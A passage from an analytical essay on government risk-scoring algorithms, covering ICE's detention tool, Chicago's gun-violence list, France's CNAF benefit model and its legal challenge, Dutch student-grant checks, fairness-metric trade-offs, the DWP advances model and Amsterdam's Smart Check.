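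*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) measured the effect of the software change by comparing decisions just before and just after it. The mix of people arrested is unlikely to alter overnight, so a sudden shift in decisions probably comes from the software. Releases, including those on bond, fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. The tool began recommending detention in more than nine cases out of ten, and officers followed it almost as readily as before. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who chose release.

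Before the change, officers rejected well over half of the tool's release recommendations but almost none of its recommendations to detain. The old release option therefore gave people limited protection, though their chance of release still halved after it was removed. Hausman could not tell how much of this drop came from removing the option and how much from new flight-risk scores introduced at the same time.

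### *Velesaca* and the New York figures

The change in New York was much larger. The NYCLU and The Bronx Defenders, a legal aid organisation, sued in February 2020 in what is now usually called *Velesaca v. Decker*. They alleged that ICE's New York office had adopted an unannounced policy of detaining nearly everyone it arrested. Hausman analysed the office's records for them. The last row of the table comes from Newsday's report of a later court order.

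| ICE's New York office | Released | Bond set |
|---|---|---|
| January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 16% | 13% |
| 6 June 2017 to September 2019 | under 2% | under 0.1% |
| March 2022 to February 2025 | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The share of people detained without bond rose from 53% to 96% among those the tool rated as both a low danger and a low flight risk. The new flight-risk scores may have changed who counted as low-risk, so the release rate for all arrests is the safer comparison. That rate fell much further than the halving that Hausman later linked to the software, which suggests that the tool was only part of the cause in New York.

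ICE denied having a policy of refusing release, and did not argue that such a policy would be lawful. It said officers considered each person individually, and pointed out that 2,108 of the 2,477 people the office arrested in the 2019 fiscal year had convictions or pending criminal charges. Hellerstein replied that ICE had not claimed this share jumped around 2017, so the share could not explain an abrupt fall in releases. In March 2020 he barred the office from applying stricter release practices than it had used before 6 June 2017.

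The plaintiffs soon returned to court, saying that ICE had kept using the altered tool, according to the ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*. A settlement in March 2022 required an individual decision in every covered case, although ICE maintained that it had never had a no-release policy, as Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022) reports. In August 2025 Hellerstein found that the office had not measurably changed its practices, and he ordered ICE to draw up a compliance plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers. The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law* adds that the order extends the monitoring by a day for every day that ICE fails to comply.

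The tool's current status is less clear than the lawsuit's. The 2025 findings are based on officers' decisions and do not establish how the software is now set up. Neither they nor Hausman's article indicates that ICE has restored the release recommendation. A separate dispute over when detention is mandatory could make the score matter less, because a risk score cannot affect whether someone is detained if the law requires detention. In a 2025 case reproduced by FindLaw, a New York court had to decide whether a man who had lived in the country for about two years came under a law that requires detention or one that gives officials discretion. The court ordered his release. In February 2026, another New York judge ruled that a detainee came under the discretionary law and was entitled to a bond hearing, according to Habeas Dockets (2026). ICE has meanwhile adopted other kinds of scoring,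 including scores for how likely a person is to be found at an address.

### Predictive value in Chicago

Unlike the RCA, Chicago's Strategic Subject List was publicly tested against what later happened to the people on it. The police department began the list in 2013 to identify people likely to be involved in gun violence. The first version relied on arrest links to homicide victims, such as having been arrested with someone who was later killed. Later versions scored people from 0 to 500, based on features such as age at latest arrest, arrests for violence, drugs or weapons, and how often they had been shot or assaulted. By 2017 the department had scored almost 400,000 people.

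Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, evaluated the 2013 pilot in *Predictions put into practice* (2016). They compared the 426 people on the list with similar people who were not on it, and examined the city's homicide trend. People on the list were no less likely than the comparison group to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The programme had no detectable effect on homicides in the city.

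Over the following year Chicago had 405 homicide victims, three of whom were on the list. Precision and recall for this outcome were both about 0.7%, meaning that more than 99% of the people on the list were not killed and more than 99% of the victims were not on it. People on the list still faced nearly 50 times the average risk of being killed that year, which was about 0.015% in a city of 2.7 million people. But homicide was so rare that even this large increase in risk was little help in predicting whether any one person would be killed.

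One possible explanation for the higher arrest rate, suggested by the RAND team, is that some officers used the list to find leads for unsolved shootings. Those arrests may have been sound, but a list meant to protect people at risk would then have been used mainly as a list of suspects. District commanders had received little guidance on what to do with the names. The department responded that the evaluation covered an early version and that it had since improved the model and how officers used it.

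In an advisory published in January 2020, the city's inspector general found that the later models' scores and risk tiers were unreliable, that the department had trained officers poorly, and that controls on who could see the data were inadequate. The inspector general also warned that the models could attach consequences to arrests that never led to a conviction. The department had already shut the programme down in November 2019, after about six years.

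### The agencies' case for a threshold

An agency with 100,000 claims and staff for 1,000 checks needs some way to choose which claims to check. Random checks would find 20 fraudulent claims, compared with 60 using the ranking, and would trouble 980 people who had committed no fraud instead of 940. Agencies can also point to the savings the DWP reports from its advances model. In their view, any enforcement will involve checking some people who have committed no fraud, and the ranking slightly reduces that number.

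They can add that a threshold makes the choice visible. A legislature can ask why a 5% chance of fraud is enough to open an investigation, but it has no such number to question when a caseworker feels that a file looks suspicious. The RCA partly supports this argument. Because the software logged its recommendations, Hausman could link a fall in releases to a change made on a single day, which would have been much harder if managers had just told officers to be stricter.

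Outsiders could see the RCA's thresholds only after Evans and Koulish spent more than six years on requests, appeals and litigation. The department at first replied that it had no records of how the tool calculated risk. Neither the immigration judges who review detention nor the detainees see the tool's result.

What the threshold triggers also matters. A 6% chance of fraud may justify asking someone for payslips, but it is a very poor reason to stop their payments. The agency in the example could ask all 1,000 people for documents and suspend a payment only if a caseworker then found a specific discrepancy. It would make the same number of checks, and most of the 940 people wrongly selected would spend an evening finding documents instead of losing a month's income.

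## Direct and indirect discrimination

The people an agency wrongly selects are seldom representative of everyone it scores. If irregular earnings raise the score, the agency will more often check people from groups in which irregular earnings are common, including those who have made no mistake. Discrimination can be direct or indirect, and the agency's available defences depend heavily on which kind a court finds.

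### Two definitions

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin. The analysts at Ruth's agency would be discriminating directly if they doubled the odds for women, because Ruth would then rank above a man with identical records.

Indirect discrimination involves a rule that applies equally to everyone. For example, the agency's model doubles the odds for anyone with variable earnings. If more women than men work changing shifts, the rule puts women at a particular disadvantage and is unlawful unless the agency can justify it. The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 and the UK's Equality Act 2010 both define the two forms roughly this way, and neither law requires proof that anyone meant to harm the group.

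An agency can often justify indirect discrimination. EU law allows direct discrimination on grounds of ethnic origin only under narrow exceptions, which are of little use to a benefits office. Agencies therefore have good reason to present a criterion as neutral, though courts sometimes find that such a criterion discriminates directly. For example, the EU Court of Justice treats refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant as direct sex discrimination, since only women can be refused for that reason.

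Protected characteristics vary between laws. The Race Equality Directive does not cover differences of treatment based on nationality, but other laws do. The Dutch childcare-benefits model and a UK visa tool both used nationality as an input. French law protects 26 characteristics, including family situation, place of residence and vulnerability resulting from a person's economic situation. The last of these is a serious problem for anyone building a model for means-tested benefits, because income determines who receives them and how much they receive.

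### How the test for indirect discrimination works

Suppose Ruth's agency scores 600 women and 400 men (invented figures), and its analysts compare the current model with one that ignores variable earnings.

| Model | Women selected | Men selected | Serious overpayments found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 110 (18.3%) | 40 (10%) | 60 |
| Without variable earnings | 90 (15%) | 60 (15%) | 57 |

The test begins with choosing a comparator group. Here, the group is the men the agency also scores, rather than men in general, because only claimants can be selected. A poorly chosen group can hide a disparity or make one appear where none exists. Analysts who looked only at the 150 people selected would see that 73% were women and might overlook that 60% of claimants are women.

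The next element is disadvantage. Women are almost twice as likely as men to be selected, and EU law sets no fixed ratio above which such a gap counts as a disadvantage. In *CHEZ*, a 2015 case, the EU Court of Justice held that a disadvantage need not be especially serious to count. The case concerned an electricity company in the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa that had placed meters six or seven metres up in a mainly Roma district, to stop tampering, and at normal height elsewhere. The ruling appears to weaken any argument by an agency that a check is not a disadvantage because it changes nobody's entitlement. Once claimants have shown facts that suggest discrimination, the burden of proof moves to the other side.

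The agency must then name a legitimate aim, such as paying people the right amount. The court has repeatedly held that saving money is not enough by itself, at least in sex discrimination cases. The method must also be suitable, meaning that it serves the aim. The current model meets this requirement because it does far better than random checks would.

Necessity is harder to show, because the agency must have no less harmful method that would work as well. The second model selects women and men at the same rate and finds 57 overpayments, compared with the current model's 60. The agency could argue that the alternative therefore works less well, but a judge would then consider proportionality, weighing the harm against the benefit. The current model finds three more overpayments but checks 20 more women. I suspect few judges would find that justified, and the agency would certainly struggle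 to defend it if a check meant suspended payments.

In *CHEZ* the court left the final weighing to the Bulgarian judges but told them to consider how the meters stigmatised a whole district where most residents had not tampered with a meter.

### The American requirement of intent

US constitutional law generally prohibits only intentional discrimination. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the Washington police had failed a written test at about four times the rate of white applicants. The Supreme Court held that unequal results do not by themselves violate the guarantee of equal protection, and that the claimant must show a discriminatory purpose. Three years later, in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney*, the Court added that officials must have chosen the policy because of its effect on the group, not merely despite knowing about that effect.

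The need to prove that officials wanted a disparity makes a constitutional challenge to a ranking very difficult. Nobody has shown, for example, that officials wanted the racial gap in IRS audits. Even if the IRS had learned of the gap and kept the same model, that would probably not have helped a claimant under *Feeney*.

Some US statutes go further than the constitution, notably in employment. For public services, the main statute is Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers bodies that receive federal money. But since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) private individuals have been able to sue under it only for intentional discrimination, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed the rules against unequal effects from its own Title VI regulations.

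### Why deleting a variable leaves its proxies

Many agencies respond to these laws by removing protected characteristics from their models. This prevents the most obvious kind of direct discrimination, but other variables can carry much of the same information.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 students, 200 have a migration background. Half of those 200 live close to their parents, compared with a fifth of the other 800. An agency that checks everyone who lives close to their parents will check 100 students with a migration background and 160 others. Students with a migration background make up 20% of the whole group but 38% of those checked, even though the agency has never recorded anyone's origin. Distance from parents is a proxy for migration background, and a model with a dozen such variables can combine several weak proxies into a strong one.

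Deleting a variable such as nationality can also change the weights of the variables that remain. Suppose foreign nationals have more overpayments because the residence rules are hard to follow. If the model is fitted without nationality, part of that extra risk will be assigned to other features common among foreign nationals, such as moving in and out of a benefit. Everyone with that feature then gets a higher score, including people to whom the residence rules never applied.

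Deleting the characteristic from the agency's records altogether would make matters worse, because nobody could then measure the gap directly.

### What the French model predicts

France's national family-benefits fund, CNAF, supplies the model that local offices use to choose whom to check. CNAF calculates more than 13 million scores a month from the data of over 32 million people, according to La Quadrature du Net (2026), the digital rights group leading a legal challenge to the system. Each score estimates the probability that a household has received at least €600 too much over at least six months.

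That target has not changed since the 2018 version, which CNAF built on data from October 2015 to March 2017 and used from late 2019. The version in use since January 2026 draws on 12,000 randomly chosen files. It consists of two models, because France has begun to pre-fill income declarations with data from employers and social security bodies. One model covers the months before pre-filling and the other the months after. For a typical household scored in January 2026, the calculation was:

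*score = (14 × score before pre-filling + 10 × score after pre-filling) ÷ 24*

With scores of 40% and 30%, the household would get about 36%. The first model will drop out entirely in March 2027.

For the new version, Caf says analysts could keep a sensitive variable only if the benefit rules explained its link with overpayments. They dropped the claimant's sex and address because no such explanation existed. They also dropped nationality, even though the rules differ for foreign nationals and can lead to overpayments. They removed contacts with the office, earlier checks and past disputes as well. The rule would have allowed disability benefits, but analysts left them out because they added too little statistically.

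The table lists some of the remaining variables. As in Ruth's score, each feature multiplies the odds by a set amount, called an odds ratio, relative to a reference category. The last column gives the percentage of sampled files with each feature that had such an overpayment. For all files, the figure was 18%.

| Feature | Before pre-filling | After pre-filling | Files with the targeted overpayment |
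|---|---|---|---|
| Partner without work | 1.3 | 1.3 | 29% |
| Child over 19 at home | 1.5 | 2.1 | 32% |
| Benefits of €200 to €1,400 a month | 1.5 | 1.8 | 21% |
| Benefits above €1,400 a month | 1.9 | 2.9 | 33% |
| In-work benefit above €250 a month | 2.7 | 2.6 | 42% |
| Minimum-income benefit above €560 a month | 1.8 | not used | 37% |
| Self-employment | not used | 1.8 | 44% |
| Repeated large downward corrections of pre-filled income | not used | 2.9 | 48% |
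| Both partners working | 0.8 | 0.8 | 8% |
| Income at least twice the minimum wage | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4% |

Under the second model, a household with a child over 19, €900 a month in benefits and an in-work benefit of €260 has nearly ten times the reference odds (2.1 × 1.8 × 2.6). A well-paid couple who both work and receive little in benefits have about a third of the reference odds (0.8 × 0.4). The first household's odds are about 30 times the couple's.

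### The internal study of group effects

In October 2025 CNAF's statistics department compared the households with the highest 5% of scores with all households that received benefits in 2024. The study covered both the old and new models. CNAF shared it with its ethics committee. Some of the claimant organisations sit on that committee, and they gave the study to the court.

La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations*, a brief dated 30 January 2026, lists the groups that the study found over-represented under the new model. They include recipients of the minimum-income and in-work benefits, unemployed people, and households with an income of up to one minimum wage. They also include single-parent households (particularly those headed by women), families who receive an allowance for a disabled child, couples in which one or both partners are foreign, and people from outside the EU.

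The new model does not use sex, nationality or disability benefits, yet groups defined by each of them are over-represented in its top scores. This is good evidence that other inputs are acting as proxies. It does not show that the model overestimates these groups' risk, since a group can be over-represented just because it has more overpayments.

### The case before the Conseil d'État

Fifteen organisations brought case 498440 before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, in October 2024, and ten more joined in January 2026. Formally, they are challenging CNAF's refusal to repeal its decision to use the scoring system. They wrote their original application, which Amnesty International (2024) published in English, without access to the code then in use. CNAF published the new version's code on 15 January 2026. According to the claimants, CNAF filed a defence five days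 later in which it still argued for keeping the current code secret and did not mention the publication.

The Défenseur des droits, France's rights ombudsman, sent the court an opinion in October 2025. According to the claimants, the ombudsman confirmed that the system discriminates and found no legitimate aim that could justify the over-representation. The opinion carries weight but does not bind the court.

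EU data protection law restricts decisions that significantly affect people and are based solely on automated processing. CNAF argues that a score is not an administrative act and that opening a check does not meet the legal conditions either. The claimants rely on *SCHUFA*, a 2023 judgment in which the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision. Inspectors may not see the scores, but they work from lists in score order, and minutes of CNAF's ethics committee record that files in the top 1% are checked almost exhaustively. For those files, at least, it is hard to argue that the score has little influence on who is checked.

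**Is the system proportionate?** The claimants say that CNAF's own statistics show the scoring to be less effective than its other kinds of check, and that CNAF has to prove otherwise. CNAF disputes this. It can point to a real need for checks, because the national audit court had been unable to certify the family branch's accounts for two years running, according to a record of an Assemblée nationale inquiry. That supports the system's aim but is little evidence that this method is necessary.

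CNAF argues that its internal study is not reliable or meaningful enough to prove indirect discrimination. The claimants reply that the study covered every recipient, so it has no sampling error, and that the top 5% of scores includes nearly everyone inspectors check because of their score. There were 254,158 such checks in 2021, equal to about 1.9% of households. The reply is persuasive but incomplete, because the people checked are only part of the top 5% and may differ from the rest. CNAF can settle the point by publishing the make-up of the group checked, which it has promised to monitor.

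CNAF also says that the model targets low-income households "by construction", but targets households with no income less, because they have less to declare wrongly. Random checks, or checks on the largest payments, would put more pressure on these households. The claimants treat the words "by construction" as an admission. CNAF's point matters for necessity, since an alternative that moves the burden onto even poorer people is not obviously less harmful, but it doesn't excuse the burden on the working poor.

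CNAF says it needs information about income and family to calculate benefits. The claimants answer that using this information to work out what someone is owed is different from using it to decide whom to investigate. They also argue that any protected criterion with an odds ratio above 1 is direct discrimination. A separate brief published by ANAS, the social workers' association, argues that targeting single-parent families is direct discrimination based on sex.

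The claimants are right that the two uses differ. Their test based on odds ratios is less sound, because whether a ratio exceeds 1 depends on the reference category. Single people are in the reference category for household activity, so their ratio is 1. If the analysts had instead chosen two-earner couples, whose ratio is 0.8, as the reference category, single people would have a ratio of 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25, and nobody's rank would change.

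A variable can also measure something other than its name suggests. The first model has a ratio of 1.9 for maintenance payments, which the claimants count as discrimination based on family situation. But the ratio is the same for people who declare receiving no maintenance, and together the two groups make up 55% of files. The variable seems mainly to separate people who file quarterly income declarations from those who don't. That weakens the argument about family situation but strengthens the argument about poverty, because the benefits that require these declarations go to people on low incomes.

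CNAF's stronger defence is that French law permits the use of economic criteria where the aim is legitimate and the means are necessary and appropriate, and that no model of means-tested benefits could avoid them. If the court accepts that using such criteria can be justified, the direct and indirect claims will depend on much the same evidence. Otherwise, almost any risk model for these benefits could be unlawful in France.

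If the Conseil d'État finds the earlier refusal lawful, the claimants ask it to end the system from 1 January 2026 because of the new model. They also ask it to refer the case to the EU Court of Justice, whose answer would apply across the Union. They expected a hearing in spring 2026, but it is unclear whether the Conseil d'État has since ruled or made a referral. In November 2026 La Quadrature du Net (2026) announced a separate lawsuit over benefit checks that local offices carry out at the request of the police.

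### The Dutch student-grant checks

The Dutch government has already conceded a similar argument. DUO, the agency that pays student grants, gave a larger grant to students who lived away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023 it used a risk profile to look for students who claimed the larger grant while living at home. The profile assigned a higher risk to students who attended a vocational college instead of a university, were young, or lived near their parents. Staff then chose students for further investigation, which could include a home visit and questions to neighbours. Students whom DUO judged to be living at home had to repay money and could be fined.

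None of the criteria is based on origin, but students with a migration background more often attend vocational colleges and live near their parents, for example with an aunt or a grandparent in the same city. In 2023 Dutch journalists reported that almost all the students whom lawyers had represented in these disputes had a migration background. This was a reason to investigate, but it did not establish the share among all the students DUO selected, because those who hire a lawyer may differ from the rest.

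Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, later produced better evidence by examining the profile using records of more than 250,000 students and figures on origin from the national statistics office. It found that students with a non-European migration background were more likely than students of Dutch origin to receive a high risk score and to be selected for a home visit.

In March 2024 the education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, acknowledged indirect discrimination and apologised. That November the Dutch data protection authority concluded that DUO had treated students unequally without a proper justification, which made the processing unlawful. The government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students. It returned the money whether or not a student had been living at home, because DUO's method of choosing whom to investigate had tainted the evidence.

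### Whether a higher error rate can justify more checks

CNAF's figures support answering yes. Among households that receive more than €250 a month in in-work benefit, 42% had the targeted overpayment, compared with 11% of those that receive none. A check in the first group is therefore almost four times as likely to find an overpayment. If the agency had to check both groups equally, it would find fewer overpayments and trouble more people whose payments were right. On this view, the unequal selection reflects a real difference between the groups, and ignoring that difference would be unfair to everyone at low risk.

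One reason to answer no is that the other 58% of the first group have no large overpayment but face extra checks because of errors by people in similar circumstances. The Dupnitsa residents who had never tampered with a meter were in much the same position. The state is also partly responsible for the error rate, which Caf attributes to the complicated declarations recipients must file every quarter, not to dishonesty. In the model for pre-filled declarations, the amount of minimum-income benefit no longer raises the score. If an agency can prevent errors by improving a form, it has a weaker claim that it needs to investigate the people who filled it in.

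The law generally forbids using a protected characteristic itself, even if the statistics are accurate. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU Court of Justice struck down a rule that let insurers charge men and women different premiums on the basis of sound actuarial data. But a circumstance that causes errors, such as fluctuating income, can justify more checks if the agency proves the link and has no less harmful way of dealing with the errors.

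DUO could not justify its criteria. CNAF is better placed to show the link, because it has a random sample and a stated reason for each variable. It has promised to test necessity by comparing the model's results with those of random selection and of simply checking the largest payments, but its published account of the model does not include the results of that comparison.

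## When measures of equal treatment conflict

A promise to treat groups equally is vague unless it specifies what should be equal. An agency could select the same share of each group. It could try to be right equally often about the people it selects from each group. Or it could give people who have done nothing wrong the same chance of being checked in every group. All three are reasonable measures of fairness, but the same ranking can satisfy one and fail another.

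### Two groups of 1,000

Suppose an agency scores 1,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B. In group A, 10% have a serious overpayment, and in group B 20% do. The model has a precision of 50% and a recall of 60% in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a serious overpayment | 100 | 200 |
| People selected | 120 | 240 |
| Selected, with an overpayment | 60 | 120 |
| Selected, without one | 60 | 120 |
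| Selection rate | 12% | 24% |
| Precision | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 6.7% (60 of 900) | 15% (120 of 800) |

This model is fair when judged by equal precision, because half the selections in each group are right. But it fails on equal selection rates, because the agency checks group B twice as often, and on equal false positive rates, because a person in group B with no overpayment is more than twice as likely to be checked as a similar person in group A.

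The agency could shrink these gaps by setting a higher threshold for group B. This would keep only the cases with the strongest signs of an overpayment, so precision would rise. The table shows invented results for group B under three rules.

| Rule for group B | Selected | With an overpayment | Without one | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same precision and recall as A | 240 | 120 | 120 | 50% | 15% |
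| Same selection rate as A | 120 | 72 | 48 | 60% | 6.0% |
| Nearly the same false positive rate as A | 130 | 77 | 53 | 59% | 6.6% |

Equal selection rates and equal false positive rates give almost the same result here, because most people in both groups have no overpayment. The harder choice is between either of them and equal precision. If the agency switches from equal precision to nearly equal false positive rates, it spares 67 people in group B a pointless check but misses 43 more overpayments.

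Setting a separate threshold for each group may itself be direct discrimination in law, because the agency would have to know which group each person belongs to and treat people with the same score differently on that basis.

### What the mathematics rules out

A single formula connects the measures:

*false positive rate = (base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)) × ((1 − precision) ÷ precision) × recall*

For group B, the false positive rate is (0.2 ÷ 0.8) × (0.5 ÷ 0.5) × 0.6, or 15%. If two groups have the same precision and recall but different base rates, only the first term differs, so their false positive rates must differ too, unless the model makes no false selections.

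*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows how two measures of equal treatment can conflict, using the example of COMPAS, a score that some US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. ProPublica, a news organisation, had reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than white defendants who did not reoffend to have received a high score. The developer replied that a high score was about equally accurate for both groups. Both claims could be true because recorded reoffending was more common among the Black defendants.

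Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They started from three conditions:

- A score means the same in each group, so that 30% of the people who score 30% have the outcome.
- People who have the outcome get the same average score in each group.
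- People who do not have the outcome get the same average score in each group.

A model can meet all three only if the base rates are equal or its predictions are perfect.

An agency could still have equal precision and equal false positive rates if it accepted unequal recall. In the example, it would have to select about 107 people in group B and find only 53 overpayments, which means ranking that group less accurately than it could. It could not also have equal selection rates. With the same selection rate and precision, each group would have the same number of false positives, but out of 900 people in one group and 800 in the other, so the false positive rates would differ.

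A more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, though it cannot close them all. The theorems therefore do not mean that every improvement on one measure makes another worse.

The theorems also take the base rates as given. If caseworkers have searched group B's files more thoroughly in the past, part of its higher rate comes from that more thorough searching, and equal precision may only show that the model has learned the caseworkers' habits. A random control sample can show whether a gap in base rates is real, as long as staff judge both groups' cases the same way.

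### The UK benefit-advances model

An advance lets a new Universal Credit claimant borrow up to the amount of the first estimated payment. *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that after the DWP began taking requests for advances online, it received a suspected 100,000 fraudulent ones in about 18 months, worth between £98 million and £147 million. The department's response included a model that scores requests as they arrive and refers the riskiest to an official before payment. The department has used the model since May 2022, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. Big Brother Watch says in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that the model scores around one million people a year.

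In July 2025 the DWP published a fairness assessment covering April 2024 to March 2025. For each group, the department divided the referral rate (the selection rate) by that of a comparison group. It did the same for precision, the share of referrals that officials later refused. It calls a gap "notable" if the ratio is below 0.80 or above 1.25.

| Group | Compared with | Referral rate | Precision |
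|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35 to 44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People not reporting one | 0.37 | 0.55 |

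People aged 66 and over can get Universal Credit only in unusual circumstances and made up 0.1% of the data, so the figure of 49.24 is less alarming than it looks.

Whether the model treated non-UK nationals equally depends on the measure. It fails the standard of equal selection rates because it referred them at 2.27 times the rate of UK nationals, but it meets the standard of equal precision because officials refused almost the same proportion of referrals in both groups. The department did not publish false positive rates, but these figures allow a good estimate of how the rates compare. If referrals are 2.27 times as common among non-UK nationals and wrong equally often, wrong referrals are also about 2.27 times as common. Fraud is rare enough that dividing by the number of honest applicants, rather than all applicants, would barely change the result. An honest non-UK national was therefore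 more than twice as likely as an honest UK national to have a request held up for checking.

The figures for people aged 55 to 65 are worse, because no measure in the table is in their favour. Suppose the model refers 100 of every 10,000 requests from people aged 35 to 44, and officials refuse 20 of them and approve 80. The published ratios then imply 280 referrals for every 10,000 requests from people aged 55 to 65, of which officials refuse about 32 and approve 248. The older group therefore faces about three times as many needless checks. The department accepted that the model was not working as well as expected for some age groups, and promised to retrain it.

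### How the department judged its own results

The DWP considers it a good sign when a group's referral ratio and precision ratio are both above 1 or both below 1. It reasons that a group with more fraud should be referred more often, and that more of its referrals should be correct.

This reasoning is faulty because precision is a share of the people referred, not of the whole group. In the example of groups A and B, group B has twice as much fraud or error, the model works equally well for both, and the ratios are 2.00 and 1.00. Under the department's test, that would be an inconsistency that needs attention. The department did list nationality among the disparities it wanted to reduce. That disparity is a concern because of the extra burden on honest non-UK nationals, not because precision is equal.

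The same test was too lenient about the model's treatment of couples. The department described the outcome for couples as good because both of their ratios are below 1. Yet the model referred couples almost as often as single claimants, and those referrals led to a refusal only about a quarter as often. Precision can differ somewhat between groups even when the scores are accurate, but a fourfold difference suggests that the model greatly overestimates the risk for couples. The result for people who report an illness raises the same concern, though less strongly.

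### What counts as fraud, and who went untested

All these precision figures depend on treating an official's refusal as proof of fraud, but an official might also refuse an honest applicant who cannot produce a document in time. If foreign documents are harder to verify, officials may wrongly refuse more non-UK nationals, and the model's precision for that group will look better than it is. Hiding the model's role from officials helps prevent them from deferring to the score, but their own assumptions about nationality can still affect their decisions. According to the DWP's public record of the tool, the model is also trained on the outcomes of past requests, so wrongful refusals could lead it to refer more applicants similar to those refused.

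The department tested only age, leaving out the Equality Act's eight other protected characteristics, including sex, race, disability and religion. Claimants can choose whether to answer equality questions, and the department uses the answers only if at least 70% of the relevant group respond. Too few of the people the model rated high-risk did. This caution is statistically sound, because those who answer may differ from those who don't, but it leaves the department unable to say whether the model treats women or Black claimants worse. Trendall quotes Amnesty International's warning that the DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". The US tax researchers dealt with a similar gap by estimating race.

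The department also stated that nationality is not a protected characteristic. This seems inconsistent with section 9 of the Equality Act, which defines race as including nationality. Judging by a regulator's private review, described in IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the model does not use nationality as an input. If so, the difference in referrals comes from other inputs that act as proxies for nationality. An earlier internal analysis, reported in Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, also found statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality.

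### What the model saves

The DWP calculates that the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as a random sample. To get this figure, it sends officials some randomly chosen low-risk requests and combines them "in equal proportions" with randomly chosen high-risk ones. It compares the refusal rate among the model's high-risk requests with the rate in this combined sample. If half the combined sample were high-risk, the ratio could not exceed 2, even if officials approved every low-risk request. The department presumably took the same fraction of each kind, or weighted the results, so that the sample resembled requests as a whole.

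A model can be 2.9 times better than chance and still be wrong in most of its referrals. The department estimates that fraud and error on advances in 2024–25 came to between £0 and £60 million out of £0.8 billion, or at most 7.5%. If 7.5% of requests were fraudulent, about 22% of referrals would be correct and the rest would be false positives. This is a rough guide because the department's estimate is a share of money, not of requests, but a lower fraud rate would mean that even fewer referrals were correct.

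The savings are small. Schofield (2025), the department's most senior official, wrote in a letter to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, that the model had directly saved less than £5.0 million over three years by identifying around 7,000 requests that officials then refused. That is no more than about £714 per request. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) gives an estimate of £4.5 billion for the department's savings from all counter-fraud work between April 2022 and March 2025, so the model's share is about a tenth of 1%. When journalists asked whether the model had saved more than it cost, the department did not clarify, according to Trendall.

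Schofield argued that the department's overall controls had prevented much more fraud indirectly. Advances fraud was estimated at £20–85 million in 2021–22 and £0–60 million in 2024–25. These ranges overlap, so they do not prove that fraud fell, let alone that the model reduced it. Schofield also acknowledged that the department has no formal programme of random checks to measure how many advance requests are fraudulent.

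The best argument for the model is that its mistakes usually do little harm. When officials approved a request the model had referred, the median delay was one day, and the department used to require everyone to attend an appointment before getting an advance. But the median doesn't show how long the longest waits were, and it excludes anyone whom an official wrongly refused. Long waits and wrongful refusals matter because people ask for advances when they cannot cover their bills until the first payment.

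An assessment of the model's effectiveness was due to give details of the retraining. DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), dated 10 July and published by the committee in September, is about that assessment. The ratios in the table predate any retraining, so they may no longer describe the model in use.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The DWP published its comparisons after the model had been running for three years. Amsterdam chose a fairness measure before using its model on any live cases, then tried to make the model meet it.

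Every welfare application in Amsterdam goes to a caseworker, who can send a suspicious one to the investigations department. Investigators may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to an official interviewed for the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model intended to eventually replace the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It predicted savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

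Smart Check used an explainable boosting machine, a model that learns a separate effect for each input and adds the effects together, so that staff can see what each input contributed to a score. Its 15 inputs included earlier applications for benefits, the value of the applicant's assets and the number of addresses on file. *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's public record of the tool, also lists information on income and housing. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because these can act as proxies for ethnic origin. Applications that scored above 0.56 went for investigation.

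The labels came from about 3,400 past investigations. Staff had judged more than half of those cases worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged around 7% of people. The city admitted that its labels involved subjective judgment.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for the original model on four measures.

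| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Group worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
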